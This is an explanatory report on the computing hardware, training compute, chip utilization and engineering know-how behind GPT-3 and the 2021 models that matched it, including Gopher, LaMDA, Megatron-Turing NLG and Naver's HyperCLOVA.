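# Compute access and know-how in the 2021 race to match GPT-3

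## What did it take to train GPT-3, and what counts as matching it?

GPT-3 is a large language model, a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, described it in May 2020. Over the next two years, about a dozen organisations in the United States, Britain, China, South Korea and Israel trained language models of similar size. Nearly all of them had access to a cluster of roughly a thousand or more accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend processors. They also needed staff who knew how to train one model on that many chips at once. Whether the chips or the knowledge were harder to get matters for policy because it affects whether AI developers can slow their rivals by keeping research findings secret. Secrecy hinders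 a rival that has the chips but lacks the knowledge, and makes little difference to one that cannot get the chips.

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It was ten times larger than any earlier dense model. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token (a word or piece of a word), whereas a sparse model uses only some. GPT-3 processed 300 billion tokens in training, including repeats. OpenAI's collection held about 500 billion tokens, and the team sampled more often from the sources it rated highly, so the run went through Wikipedia 3.4 times and through less than half of the filtered web pages.

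Other developers took notice because GPT-3 could pick up many tasks from a written instruction or a few dozen examples placed in its input. Earlier language models generally needed fine-tuning, a further round of training on thousands of labelled examples, for each new task. Without fine-tuning, GPT-3 correctly answered 71.2% of the general-knowledge questions in TriviaQA, against 68.0% for a fine-tuned system that could look things up in a store of documents. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage, it reached 86.4%, 18 points above the previous best. Its results were uneven, though. On ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another, it scored between 34% and 40%, where guessing gives 33%.

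GPT-3 used the architecture of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters, apart from a different pattern of attention (the operation that relates each token to earlier ones). Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller versions and found that prediction error fell along a smooth curve as computing power rose, with at most a slight bend at the largest scale. A reader could reasonably conclude that more computing power would produce a better model. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), an account of a research workshop on GPT-3, reports that participants found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from scale, and that several expected still larger models to do better.

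### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a model's final training run, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. For a dense model a short rule gives a good estimate, and Brown and colleagues set out the reasoning in an appendix. In the forward pass the model reads text and makes its predictions. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. In the backward pass the software works out how each parameter should change to reduce the error. This takes two calculations of about the same size as the forward pass, one for the parameters and one for the intermediate results, and so adds 4 FLOP. The total is 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

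training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens = 6 × (175 × 10^9) × (300 × 10^9) ≈ 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP

Using the more exact count of 174.6 billion parameters gives OpenAI's own figure of 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, which OpenAI also expressed as 3,640 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

The rule leaves out attention. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) gives a formula that includes it, and for GPT-3's dimensions (96 layers, a width of 12,288 and inputs of 2,048 tokens) the attention term adds just under 3%. The rule also leaves out everything except the final run, which is a larger omission. The seven smaller versions of GPT-3 together took about 4.4 × 10^22 FLOP, 14% of the main run, not counting any trial runs.

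### Memory and time

No single chip could hold the model. At 2 bytes each, GPT-3's 175 billion parameters fill 350 gigabytes, and the Nvidia V100, the GPU OpenAI used, had at most 32 gigabytes of memory. Training also needs much more memory than the parameters alone. *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on reducing memory use, counts 16 bytes per parameter for the usual method: 2 for the parameter, 2 for its gradient (the correction the backward pass calculates) and 12 for the records kept by the optimizer, the algorithm that applies the corrections. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) divides those 12 into 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the parameter and 8 for the optimizer's running statistics.

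For GPT-3 this comes to 2.8 terabytes, the memory of 88 V100s, before counting intermediate results. OpenAI may have needed less, since the GPT-3 paper credits one author with memory savings for training entirely in 2-byte numbers. Either way, the team had to split the model across chips, both within single matrix multiplications and between layers, which takes specialised software and a fast network.

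Eighty-eight V100s could hold GPT-3, but at the speed OpenAI got from its chips they would have needed more than four years to train it. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, a paper from Nvidia, Stanford and Microsoft, give a formula for the time:

training time ≈ 8 × tokens × parameters / (number of GPUs × achieved speed per GPU)

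The 8 replaces the earlier rule's 6 because the forward pass runs twice, which adds 2 FLOP per parameter per token. The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, but these take up a great deal of memory, so the software keeps only some of them and runs the forward pass again to recover the rest.

Their example is training GPT-3 on 1,024 A100s, the successor to Nvidia's V100. The numerator is 8 × (300 × 10^9) × (175 × 10^9), or 4.2 × 10^23 operations. Each GPU achieves 140 teraFLOP/s (trillion operations a second), so the cluster performs 1.43 × 10^17 operations a second and finishes in 2.9 million seconds, or 34 days. They estimate that the same job would take about 288 years on one V100, which by the same formula implies a speed of about 46 teraFLOP/s. The cluster is therefore faster by a factor of 1,024 because it has more chips, and by a further factor of about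 three because each chip is faster.

The 34 days are a projection from measured speed, with no allowance for crashes and restarts. In similar projections for other cluster sizes, the time nearly halves each time the number of GPUs doubles, from 84 days on 384 to 43 on 768 and 23 on 1,536. This depended on how the software divided the work. With a different method, Narayanan and colleagues found that the run would have taken 74 days on either 768 or 1,536 GPUs.

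### How fast the chips really run

Chips in a large training run stay well below their advertised speed because they spend part of the time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into the 6 × parameters × tokens operations the model needs. It excludes operations repeated to save memory. In the example above, 140 teraFLOP/s is 45% of the A100's peak of 312, but a quarter of those operations are repeats, so utilization is 34%.

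The utilization figure for GPT-3's own run comes from *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021), a Google and Berkeley study of energy use. OpenAI told the researchers that its V100s ran GPT-3 at 24.6 teraFLOP/s each, against a peak of 125. That is about 20% utilization, or less if OpenAI's figure includes repeated operations. Similar levels still occur in practice. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for a run on Nvidia's much newer B300 chips, using nearly the same definition.

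Estimates that assume GPUs run at peak speed are far too low. *Carbontracker* (2020), a paper on measuring the energy used in training, uses peak speed to estimate that training GPT-3 would take 310 V100s for 90 days. At the speed OpenAI reported, a 90-day run needs about 1,640 V100s.

| Estimate | Chip | Speed per chip (teraFLOP/s) | Chip-years to train GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Carbontracker*, peak speed | V100 | 130 | 77 |
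| Narayanan and colleagues, one GPU | V100 | about 46 (implied) | 288 |
| Patterson and colleagues, OpenAI's reported speed | V100 | 24.6 | 405 |
| Narayanan and colleagues, 1,024 GPUs | A100 | 140, including repeats | 95 |

As the last two rows show, a rival in 2021 with A100s and Nvidia's software needed less than a quarter of the chip-time that OpenAI had used. The A100's higher peak speed accounts for a factor of 2.5. The other factor, about 1.7, comes from better utilization, which depends on the hardware's memory and network but also on how well people program it. The number of chips a developer needs therefore depends partly on know-how.

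### The cluster that Microsoft built

In May 2020, the month the GPT-3 paper came out, Microsoft announced that it had built a supercomputer for OpenAI's exclusive use. The machine had 10,000 GPUs, more than 285,000 CPU cores and a network connection of 400 gigabits per second for each GPU server. Microsoft ranked it among the five most powerful publicly disclosed supercomputers in the world. Microsoft didn't specify the type of GPU in the announcement, but later company statements, gathered on the web page *Microsoft supercomputers*, show they were V100s.

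OpenAI published much less about its use of this machine. The GPT-3 paper gives the parameter and token counts, the total FLOP and the type of chip, and reports that training ran on "part of" a cluster from Microsoft. It does not give the number of GPUs or the length of the run. Microsoft's *Bringing AI supercomputing to customers* links GPT-3 to the supercomputer, as did Kevin Scott, the company's chief technology officer, in 2024, but neither statement shows how much of the machine OpenAI used.

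Outsiders calculated that GPT-3's training took 10,000 V100s 14.8 days. Patterson and colleagues took the number of chips from an Nvidia press release and worked out the duration from OpenAI's total FLOP and speed. They were open about this, and noted that 20 weeks on 1,000 GPUs would have worked equally well, since their energy estimate depended only on the product of chips and time. A year later, *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022) stated the 10,000 GPUs as fact. The product, about 148,000 V100-days, is more certain than the number of chips or the duration. If OpenAI used 5,000 GPUs, the run lasted about a month.

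A rival could have used a smaller machine. By the formula above, a thousand A100s would be enough, provided they shared a fast network and the rival had uninterrupted use of them for five weeks.

### What counts as matching GPT-3

The number of parameters is a poor test of whether a model matches GPT-3, though it is the obvious one. Switch Transformer, a sparse Google model, has 1.5 trillion parameters, nearly nine times as many as GPT-3. But it uses about 0.1% of them for each token, and Patterson and colleagues put its training compute at 8.2 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly a quarter of GPT-3's. Parameter count is also a poor test for dense models, because developers can train models of the same size on different amounts of text. The 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 is more than seven times the size of RoBERTa-Large, a 2019 Facebook model, but took about the same compute to train because RoBERTa-Large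 processed nearly seven times as many tokens.

Training compute is a better measure, and developers have used it. *LaMDA* (2022), the paper on Google's dialogue model of that name, compares the model's training run with GPT-3's by total FLOP. LaMDA has only 137 billion parameters, but the paper reports that training it took 3.55 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly more than GPT-3. That figure is the number of chips multiplied by their achieved speed and the training time. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 5.54 × 10^23 FLOP for the same model, which is what the 6 × parameters × tokens rule gives for the token count listed there. The second figure is more than 50% higher than the first, so small differences between models in published compute mean little.

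A GPT-3-like model is a dense text-predicting model trained with compute comparable to GPT-3's 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. The minimum is 10^23 FLOP, about a third of GPT-3's total. This allows for errors of the size just described but still excludes Switch Transformer, which is also ruled out because it is sparse.

A compute floor alone can admit models that don't match GPT-3, because a developer can use compute inefficiently. Meena, a Google chatbot model from before GPT-3, had 2.6 billion parameters, about one sixty-seventh as many as GPT-3. Patterson and colleagues put its training compute at 1.12 × 10^23 FLOP, which is above the floor. Benchmark results are therefore a necessary check, though a loose one. GPT-3's score on LAMBADA rises from 76.2% to 86.4% when the input includes worked examples, so a rival's claim to have beaten it can depend on which score the rival chose for comparison. A bug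 in a filter also left some test material in GPT-3's training text. OpenAI found the bug too late to fix it without retraining the model, which it judged too expensive.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by how efficiently the developer's methods turn it into performance. It is needed because two developers can use the same number of operations and produce models of different quality. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* reports that GLaM, a sparse Google model with seven times GPT-3's parameters, got better quality scores than GPT-3 with 2.8 times fewer accelerator-years. Part of that reduction came from newer chips and part from the sparse design.

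Know-how is what a team must know to train a GPT-3-like model. It includes research insights, which one team can write down and another can read, such as the finding that error falls predictably as compute rises. It also includes engineering skill, the practised ability to make a large run work. Microsoft, looking back on its work with OpenAI, stressed that training bigger models for longer takes a lot of infrastructure, which must run reliably for long periods. One participant in the workshop on GPT-3 compared such projects to particle accelerator experiments, which need many people with different training. The GPT-3 paper has 31 authors, and its list of contributions credits six of them with optimizing OpenAI's clusters to run the largest models efficiently.

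## What hardware did DeepMind, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft use?

Of the developers trying to match GPT-3, DeepMind, Google and Nvidia had the easiest access to chips. Google designs TPUs and runs them in its own data centres. DeepMind, a London AI laboratory with the same parent company as Google, trains its models on TPUs. Nvidia designs the A100 and kept a large cluster of them for its own use. Microsoft built its largest model of 2021 with Nvidia. These companies produced three dense models, Gopher, LaMDA and Megatron-Turing NLG, each of which took more training compute than GPT-3 by its developers' own figures. The number of chips used ranged from 1,024 for LaMDA to 4,096 for Gopher.

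### Gopher: four TPU pods for 38 days

DeepMind trained Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, in November and December 2020, about six months after OpenAI described GPT-3. It published the model a year later. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) reports that the run took 920 hours, or 38 days, on 4,096 TPU v3 chips in Google's data centre in Georgia. Gopher processed 300 billion tokens, the same number as GPT-3.

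A TPU v3 chip has two cores, each with 16 gibibytes of memory (about 17 gigabytes). For each parameter, DeepMind stored 2 bytes for the parameter itself and 8 bytes for the optimizer's running statistics, a total of 2.8 terabytes. That fills about 82 chips, not counting gradients and intermediate results.

The usual method would have needed still more memory, because it also keeps a more precise 4-byte copy of each parameter. DeepMind left this copy out to save memory and speed up training. Without it, a small correction can disappear when the software rounds the parameter back to 2 bytes. DeepMind therefore rounded up or down at random, with probabilities that preserve small corrections on average. Later tests on a 417-million-parameter model showed that random rounding did not fully make up for the missing copy, so leaving it out probably made Gopher somewhat worse. Rae and colleagues advise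 other groups to keep the copy and spread it across the chips, so that it takes up little memory on each.

DeepMind divided the work differently within and between TPU pods. A pod is a group of 1,024 TPU v3 chips with a fast dedicated network. Within each pod, DeepMind used two methods:

- In data parallelism, groups of chips process different pieces of text and then combine their gradients.
- In model parallelism, each chip holds part of a layer's matrices, and the chips exchange intermediate results as they calculate.

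Model parallelism requires a lot of communication, but the pod's network is fast enough that the two methods together added only about 10% overhead to Gopher's training. Training a model within one pod requires no other parallelism method, so mid-sized models are much simpler to train.

DeepMind trained Gopher on four pods, and connections between pods are slower than those within a pod. It therefore used pipelining across the pods, with each pod holding a different set of layers and the text passing from one pod to the next in small batches. Only the results at the boundary between two sets of layers have to cross the slower network, but some chips sit idle at the start and end of each training step because the later layers can't start until the earlier ones have finished their first batch.

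The chips spent 51% of their time on the main matrix multiplications and 17% on repeating forward-pass calculations to save memory. Pipelining took 9%, attention 8%, model parallelism 7% and the optimizer 3%, with 5% for everything else. These shares apply to the later part of the run, when DeepMind updated the model after every 6 million tokens. Earlier, when it updated the model after every 3 million, the shares for pipelining and the optimizer were about twice as large.

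### Gopher's compute and utilization

The rule from the previous section gives Gopher's training compute:

6 × (280 × 10^9) × (300 × 10^9) ≈ 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP

This is 1.6 times GPT-3's total. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* gives a slightly higher figure, 5.46 × 10^23 FLOP, because it assumes 325 billion tokens. DeepMind's own figure is 6.31 × 10^23 FLOP, which includes the repeated operations. Those add a third, and without them the figure is 4.7 × 10^23, about 6% less than the rule gives.

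The remaining gap probably comes from how Gopher represents the positions of tokens. It has 80 layers with a width of 16,384. At the standard 12 × width² parameters per layer, that makes 258 billion parameters. Nearly all the other 22 billion encode the distances between tokens. The chips can do the calculation with these parameters once for many passages, so it adds little compute per token. Redoing the compute estimate with 258 billion parameters, and adding attention and the repeated operations, gives 6.31 × 10^23 FLOP, the figure DeepMind published.

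The 4,096 chips ran for 920 hours, or 1.36 × 10^10 chip-seconds. Dividing the compute by that gives an average of 37 teraFLOP/s per chip, which is 30% of a TPU v3's peak of 123 teraFLOP/s. Counting repeated operations would raise utilization to 38%.

This assumes that all 4,096 chips ran for the full 920 hours, and DeepMind's carbon estimate supports the assumption. Rae and colleagues estimated that the run emitted 380 tonnes of carbon dioxide, using 283 watts per chip, an extra 8% for running the data centre, and 0.33 tonnes per megawatt-hour. At those rates, 4,096 chips running for 920 hours would emit 380 tonnes.

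### LaMDA: one pod for 58 days

Google described LaMDA, its 137-billion-parameter dialogue model, in January 2022. Although it was built for dialogue, LaMDA counts as a GPT-3-like model because Google first trained it to predict the next token in a broad collection of web documents and conversations. Google's researchers also used the version not fine-tuned for dialogue in work on writing programs and other general language tasks.

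*LaMDA* reports that training took 57.7 days on 1,024 TPU v3 chips, the size of one full pod. One sentence in the paper is easy to misread, since it gives the speed achieved as 123 teraFLOP/s "with 56.5% FLOPS utilization". The paper's energy estimate multiplies the two numbers, so 123 must be the peak and the speed achieved was 69.5 teraFLOP/s per chip. The total is then:

1,024 chips × (69.5 × 10^12) × (4.99 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 3.55 × 10^23 FLOP

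The hardware also suggests that the lower of LaMDA's two published compute figures is more accurate. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* gives the higher figure, 5.54 × 10^23 FLOP, which would have required each chip to average 109 teraFLOP/s, or 88% of its peak, for 57.7 days. That is implausible, given that Gopher achieved 30% on the same chip. The lower figure implies that LaMDA processed about 430 billion tokens instead of 674 billion. Even this figure may be somewhat too high. If Google's 56.5% utilization includes repeated operations, the compute by the 6 × parameters × tokens rule was about 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP, still well above the 10^23 floor for a GPT-3-like model.

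A GPT-3-like model required little of Google's hardware. At LaMDA's training speed, one pod of 1,024 TPU v3 chips would complete GPT-3's training operations in 51 days. Google had enough pods for DeepMind to use four at once in late 2020. *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (2022), a survey of large models, lists a Google speech recognition system that also used 1,024 TPU v3 chips. Google nevertheless waited until 2022 to publish PaLM, a much larger dense model that it trained on 6,144 of the newer TPU v4 chips.

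### Megatron-Turing NLG and the Selene supercomputer

Nvidia and Microsoft announced Megatron-Turing NLG (MT-NLG) in October 2021. It had 530 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (Smith, Patwary and colleagues, 2022) reports that the companies trained it on Selene, Nvidia's own supercomputer.

Selene had 560 servers with eight A100s each, or 4,480 GPUs, each with 80 gigabytes of memory. At 312 teraFLOP/s per GPU, its peak was 1.4 exaFLOP/s (1.4 × 10^18 operations a second). Nvidia's NVLink and NVSwitch connected the GPUs within each server. InfiniBand, a type of network common in supercomputers, connected the servers through 850 switches. Each server had eight InfiniBand connections of 200 gigabits per second for training, plus two more for storage. The eight training connections had a combined speed of 1,600 gigabits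 per second, four times the network speed of each GPU server in OpenAI's machine.

Few other organisations could have bought such a system. One server of this type cost at least $199,000, according to VentureBeat's *Nvidia makes massive language model available to enterprises* (2021). At that price, 560 of them would cost more than $111 million, not including the network connecting them.

The model's size determined how the companies used the GPUs. Smith and colleagues count 20 bytes of memory per parameter instead of the usual 16, because they also kept a more precise copy of each gradient. The model's 530 billion parameters therefore needed 10.6 terabytes, more than the combined memory of 132 A100s. Processing a full batch at once would have taken another 16.9 terabytes for intermediate results, even with the software storing only those at the boundaries between layers. The companies instead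 processed the batch in small pieces and discarded each piece's intermediate results after calculating its gradients.

Nvidia and Microsoft spread each copy of the model over 280 GPUs in 35 servers. The eight GPUs in a server split every matrix between them. Each server held 3 of the model's 105 layers, and the text passed through the servers in a pipeline. DeepMind needed pipelining only between pods of 1,024 chips, whereas Selene's fastest connections linked only the eight GPUs within a server. Nvidia and Microsoft therefore depended more on software to coordinate a long pipeline. They had already publicly released their two main tools for this, Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed.

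### How long did the MT-NLG run take?

Smith and colleagues do not give the length of the run, but they report enough to estimate it. In each training step, the cluster processed 1,920 passages of 2,048 tokens and then updated the model. That is 3.93 million tokens a step. The companies had collected 339 billion tokens of text and trained on 270 billion, so the run took about 68,700 steps. The paper gives the time per step for three cluster sizes, the largest of which needed 44.4 seconds:

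(270 × 10^9 tokens / 3.93 × 10^6 tokens per step) × 44.4 seconds ≈ 3.05 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 35 days

| Servers | GPUs | Copies of the model | Seconds per step | Days for 270 billion tokens | Reported teraFLOP/s per GPU | Excluding repeats | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 | 2,240 | 8 | 60.1 | 48 | 126 | 93 | 30% |
| 350 | 2,800 | 10 | 50.2 | 40 | 121 | 89 | 29% |
| 420 | 3,360 | 12 | 44.4 | 35 | 113 | 84 | 27% |

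The companies probably used about 420 servers. The abstract of a talk at @Scale, an engineering conference, mentions "over 3,000 A100 GPUs", which rules out the two smaller sizes. Kari Briski, an Nvidia vice-president, told VentureBeat that training took six weeks. That is a week longer than the estimate, which assumes that the cluster never stopped and that every step used a full batch. The companies began with batches of 32 passages and increased the size over the first 12 billion tokens. Small batches use a long pipeline inefficiently, but this probably added no more than about a day. Crashes and restarts could easily account for the rest.

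Other published GPU counts for MT-NLG are wrong. The same VentureBeat article refers at one point to 560 A100s, but 560 was the number of servers. *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* lists about 8,000 A100s, nearly twice as many as Selene had.

The reported speed of 113 teraFLOP/s per GPU includes a second forward pass, which repeats operations. Without it, the model needs 6 × (530 × 10^9) × (3.93 × 10^6), or 1.25 × 10^19, operations a step. Over 3,360 GPUs and 44.4 seconds, this is 84 teraFLOP/s per GPU. Replacing the 6 with an 8 to count the second forward pass gives 112, and attention adds just under 2%, which matches the reported figure within rounding. The same calculation reproduces the reported speeds for 280 and 350 servers. Each GPU has a peak of 312 teraFLOP/s, so utilization on 420 servers was 27%, or 36% if the repeated operations are counted.

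Adding servers brought diminishing returns. Going from 280 to 420 raised the number of GPUs by half but shortened each step by only 26%. Much of the loss came from the pipeline. Smith and colleagues give its efficiency as

efficiency = pieces / (pieces + stages − 1)

where pieces are the parts into which the software splits each copy's share of the batch, and stages are the servers in the pipeline. With 8 copies of the model, each copy processes 240 passages a step. If each piece is one passage, efficiency is 240 / (240 + 34), or 88%. With 12 copies, each processes only 160 passages and efficiency falls to 82%. This explains a little over half of the drop in speed from 126 to 113 teraFLOP/s. The companies could have offset it with a larger batch, but the paper warns that too large a batch can make the model worse.

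### Did Microsoft's Azure cloud help to train it?

Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, rents out clusters of A100s that resemble Selene. Its NDv4 machines each have eight A100s, with a 200-gigabit InfiniBand connection for every GPU, and customers can combine thousands of GPUs in one cluster. An AI-generated summary at the top of Nvidia's web page about MT-NLG lists Selene and Azure NDv4 as the machines that trained the model.

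The rest of that page contradicts the summary. It reproduces the companies' October 2021 announcement, which says the model was trained on Selene and mentions Azure NDv4 only as a system with a similar design. The version on Microsoft's site, *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, posted on 11 October, has the same wording. Smith and colleagues also mention Azure NDv4 only as an example of a cluster powerful enough for such work.

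The type of GPU also suggests that the companies used Selene. They used A100s with 80 gigabytes of memory, while Azure's original NDv4 machines had the 40-gigabyte version, as InfoQ (2021) reported. Microsoft announced its 80-gigabyte machines in November 2021, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *New Azure AI VMs Immediately Claim Top500 Supercomputer Rankings* (2021), a month after announcing the finished model. Microsoft could have used them internally earlier, so the dates alone prove little. But in the November announcement, Microsoft's Turing team described its work with Nvidia on Selene and presented the new Azure machines as a way to train large models in future.

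A model of this size ran on Azure a year after the announcement, in a speed test that was not part of training MT-NLG. Affaticati and Shelley (2022), in *Azure Scales 530B Parameter GPT-3 Model with NVIDIA NeMo Megatron*, measured 55.7 seconds per step on 175 of the 80-gigabyte machines.

Microsoft had reserved its own 10,000-GPU machine for OpenAI and used a partner's computer for MT-NLG, its largest language model of 2021. It contributed mainly software and people, including 10 of the paper's 20 authors.

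### What the extra compute achieved

Training MT-NLG took about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, 2.7 times as much as GPT-3 and 1.7 times as much as Gopher. In the table, chip-years are the number of chips multiplied by the length of the training run in years.

| Model | Chips | Days | Training compute (FLOP) | TeraFLOP/s per chip | Utilization | Chip-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | V100, number unpublished | unpublished | 3.1 × 10^23 | 24.6 | 20% | 405 |
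| Gopher | 4,096 TPU v3 | 38 | 5.0 × 10^23 | 37 | 30% | 430 |
| LaMDA | 1,024 TPU v3 | 58 | 3.55 × 10^23 | 69.5 | 56.5% | 162 |
| MT-NLG | about 3,360 A100 | at least 35 | 8.6 × 10^23 | 84 | 27% | about 325 |

The number of chips is a poor guide to training compute. LaMDA was trained on a quarter as many chips as Gopher but used 70% as much compute, because its run lasted longer and each chip worked almost twice as fast. Part of the difference in speed may come from how Google counted operations. The rest could be because LaMDA was a smaller model that fitted in one pod and did not need pipelining between pods.

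Gopher did better than GPT-3 overall, but its lead varied widely between tests. Rae and colleagues found that it beat the best published results from earlier language models, including GPT-3 and MT-NLG, on 100 of 124 tasks. Its largest gains were in reading comprehension and factual knowledge. The table shows the percentage of questions each of the three models answered correctly on some of the tests. MMLU is a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, RACE-h tests reading comprehension at high-school level, and HellaSwag and PIQA test common sense.

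| Test | GPT-3 | Gopher | MT-NLG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, with examples | 43.9 | 60.0 | not reported |
| RACE-h, with examples | 46.8 | 71.6 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA, with examples | 71.2 | 57.1 | not reported |
| LAMBADA, no examples | 76.2 | 74.5 | 76.6 |
| HellaSwag, no examples | 78.9 | 79.2 | 80.2 |
| PIQA, no examples | 81.0 | 81.8 | 82.0 |

Gopher scored far higher than GPT-3 on MMLU and RACE-h, about the same on common-sense tasks, and lower on LAMBADA and TriviaQA. Its lead on RACE-h may be partly due to how the questions were worded, since Smith and colleagues note that DeepMind used a different format from the one used for GPT-3 and MT-NLG. On LAMBADA, DeepMind had removed training documents that closely resembled the test, while OpenAI's faulty filter had left some in GPT-3's training data.

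MT-NLG slightly outperformed GPT-3 on every test in the table for which it has a score. It did better with examples in its input, scoring 84.8% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, compared with GPT-3's 77.5%.

Gopher achieved its results with only about 60% of MT-NLG's training compute. Rae and colleagues credit both its size and its training text, 27% of which came from books, compared with 16% for GPT-3. They chose the mix of sources that gave the best results in tests. Their smaller models, with up to 7.1 billion parameters, used the same text but scored no more than 31% on RACE-h, where guessing gives 25%. The text therefore did not produce high scores without a large model, and MT-NLG's score of 47.9% suggests that size alone was not enough.

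## How did Naver and AI21 Labs get enough GPUs?

Naver, which runs South Korea's leading search engine, bought a complete cluster from Nvidia in 2020. AI21 Labs, a start-up in Tel Aviv with about 40 employees, rented its GPUs from Amazon. Both companies were far smaller than Google or Microsoft, and neither designed its own chips, but by the end of 2021 each had trained a dense model using more than 10^23 FLOP, the minimum for a GPT-3-like model. Their spending gives a rough idea of what it cost to enter the race without an existing cluster.

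### Naver's ready-made supercomputer

On 5 October 2020, about four months after OpenAI described GPT-3, Nvidia (2020) announced that it would sell complete AI supercomputers under the name DGX SuperPOD. Customers could buy clusters of 20 to 140 DGX A100 servers in steps of 20, and each server had eight A100 GPUs. Nvidia expected many installations to take a few weeks. South Korea was among the first four countries due to receive the systems. Data Center Dynamics' *Naver, Linköping and C-DAC order Nvidia's DGX SuperPOD supercomputers* reported that Naver would deploy 140 servers, the largest size on offer.

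Nvidia had already built a cluster of this size for itself. Nvidia says it had 140 servers with 1,120 A100s, 170 InfiniBand switches, 15 kilometres of optical cable and 4 petabytes of fast storage. Naver therefore bought a design that Nvidia's engineers had tested on their own work, including the network, which is the hardest part to improvise. The design was a quarter of the size of Selene, the Nvidia machine that trained MT-NLG.

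Naver's supercomputer was "in-house" in the sense that Naver ran it and did not have to share it with a cloud provider's other customers. Nvidia designed it and supplied the parts. Naver Cloud (2026), the group's cloud business, says getting it to work took "countless rounds of trial and error" with Nvidia. It also calls Naver the first in the world to deploy a SuperPOD, which presumably means the first customer, since Nvidia already had one.

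Sources disagree on whether the cluster had 128 or 140 servers. *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?* (Kim, Kim et al., 2021), Naver's paper on its HyperCLOVA language models, gives 128 servers with 1,024 A100s. Nako Sung, who co-wrote the paper, gave the number as 140 in VentureBeat's *Naver's large language model is powering shopping recommendations*. Naver probably owned 140 and used 128 of them for the training runs in the paper. Naver (2023) described a machine with 2,240 A100s as twice the size of its predecessors, which fits a total of 1,120 GPUs, or 140 servers.

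The speed Naver advertised for the machine was also about twice what it could reach with HyperCLOVA. When Naver announced the model on 25 May 2021, it said the supercomputer had a capacity of 700 petaFLOP/s and had been running since October 2020. Divided among 1,120 GPUs, that is 625 teraFLOP/s each, twice the A100's usual peak of 312. An A100 can reach the higher figure only if half of the model's parameters are zeros in a fixed pattern, which lets the chip skip them. HyperCLOVA is dense, so the peak was about 350 petaFLOP/s for the whole machine and 320 for the 1,024 GPUs in the paper.

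Naver did not publish the price of its 140 servers. At $199,000 each, the minimum price used above for Selene, they would have cost about $28 million, before the network, storage, building and electricity. That was a small purchase for Naver, about 0.2% of its total assets of roughly 17 trillion won (at least $13 billion).

It is not clear that GPT-3 prompted the purchase. Nvidia's *Take the A100 Train* says Naver and the Japanese messaging service LINE wanted the machine for language models and conversational services, so large language models were at least close to its original purpose. Kang, in *Naver Takes a Step Closer to Securing AI Sovereignty*, reports a broader motive, which was Naver's belief that its services would come to depend on foreign companies if it did no research of its own on essential AI technologies.

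### Half of GPT-3's compute in under a month

Kim and colleagues report that training a model with 82 billion parameters on 150 billion tokens took 13.4 days. This is enough to work out the speed of the GPUs:

6 × (82 × 10^9) × (150 × 10^9) ≈ 7.4 × 10^22 FLOP

7.4 × 10^22 FLOP / (1,024 GPUs × 1.16 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 62 teraFLOP/s per GPU

Utilization was therefore 20%, about the same as OpenAI achieved on its older V100s, or 18% if Naver used all 1,120 GPUs. If the software repeated the forward pass, the chips were actually running at about 83 teraFLOP/s.

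Utilization of the same chip was higher elsewhere, at 27% for MT-NLG and 34% in the projection for GPT-3 by Narayanan and colleagues. At the projected speed, Naver's run would have taken 8 days instead of 13.4. Naver's paper doesn't explain the difference. Naver used an adapted version of Megatron-LM. Batch size may be one cause, since pipelines are less efficient with small batches. Kim and colleagues used batches of 1,024 passages, while Narayanan and colleagues assumed 1,536. The 13.4 days may also include interruptions.

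This lower efficiency mattered little because Naver had the machine to itself. At 62 teraFLOP/s per GPU, the 1,024 GPUs could perform all of GPT-3's training operations in 57 days.

Most of the paper's experiments use a version of the 82-billion-parameter model trained on 150 billion tokens, which falls below the 10^23 FLOP floor. Kim and colleagues compared models of different sizes at that point because not all had finished training. But they also trained this model on 300 billion tokens, the same number as GPT-3. That doubled its training compute to 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is above the floor and 47% of GPT-3's. At the same speed, this training would have taken about 27 days. It is harder to judge whether this version performed as well as GPT-3, because Naver tested its models mainly in Korean, which made up less than 0.02% of GPT-3's training text.

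### The 204-billion-parameter model

Naver announced in May 2021 that HyperCLOVA had 204 billion parameters, but the announcement did not include its training time, compute or test results. The largest model Kim and colleagues describe in their paper has 82 billion parameters.

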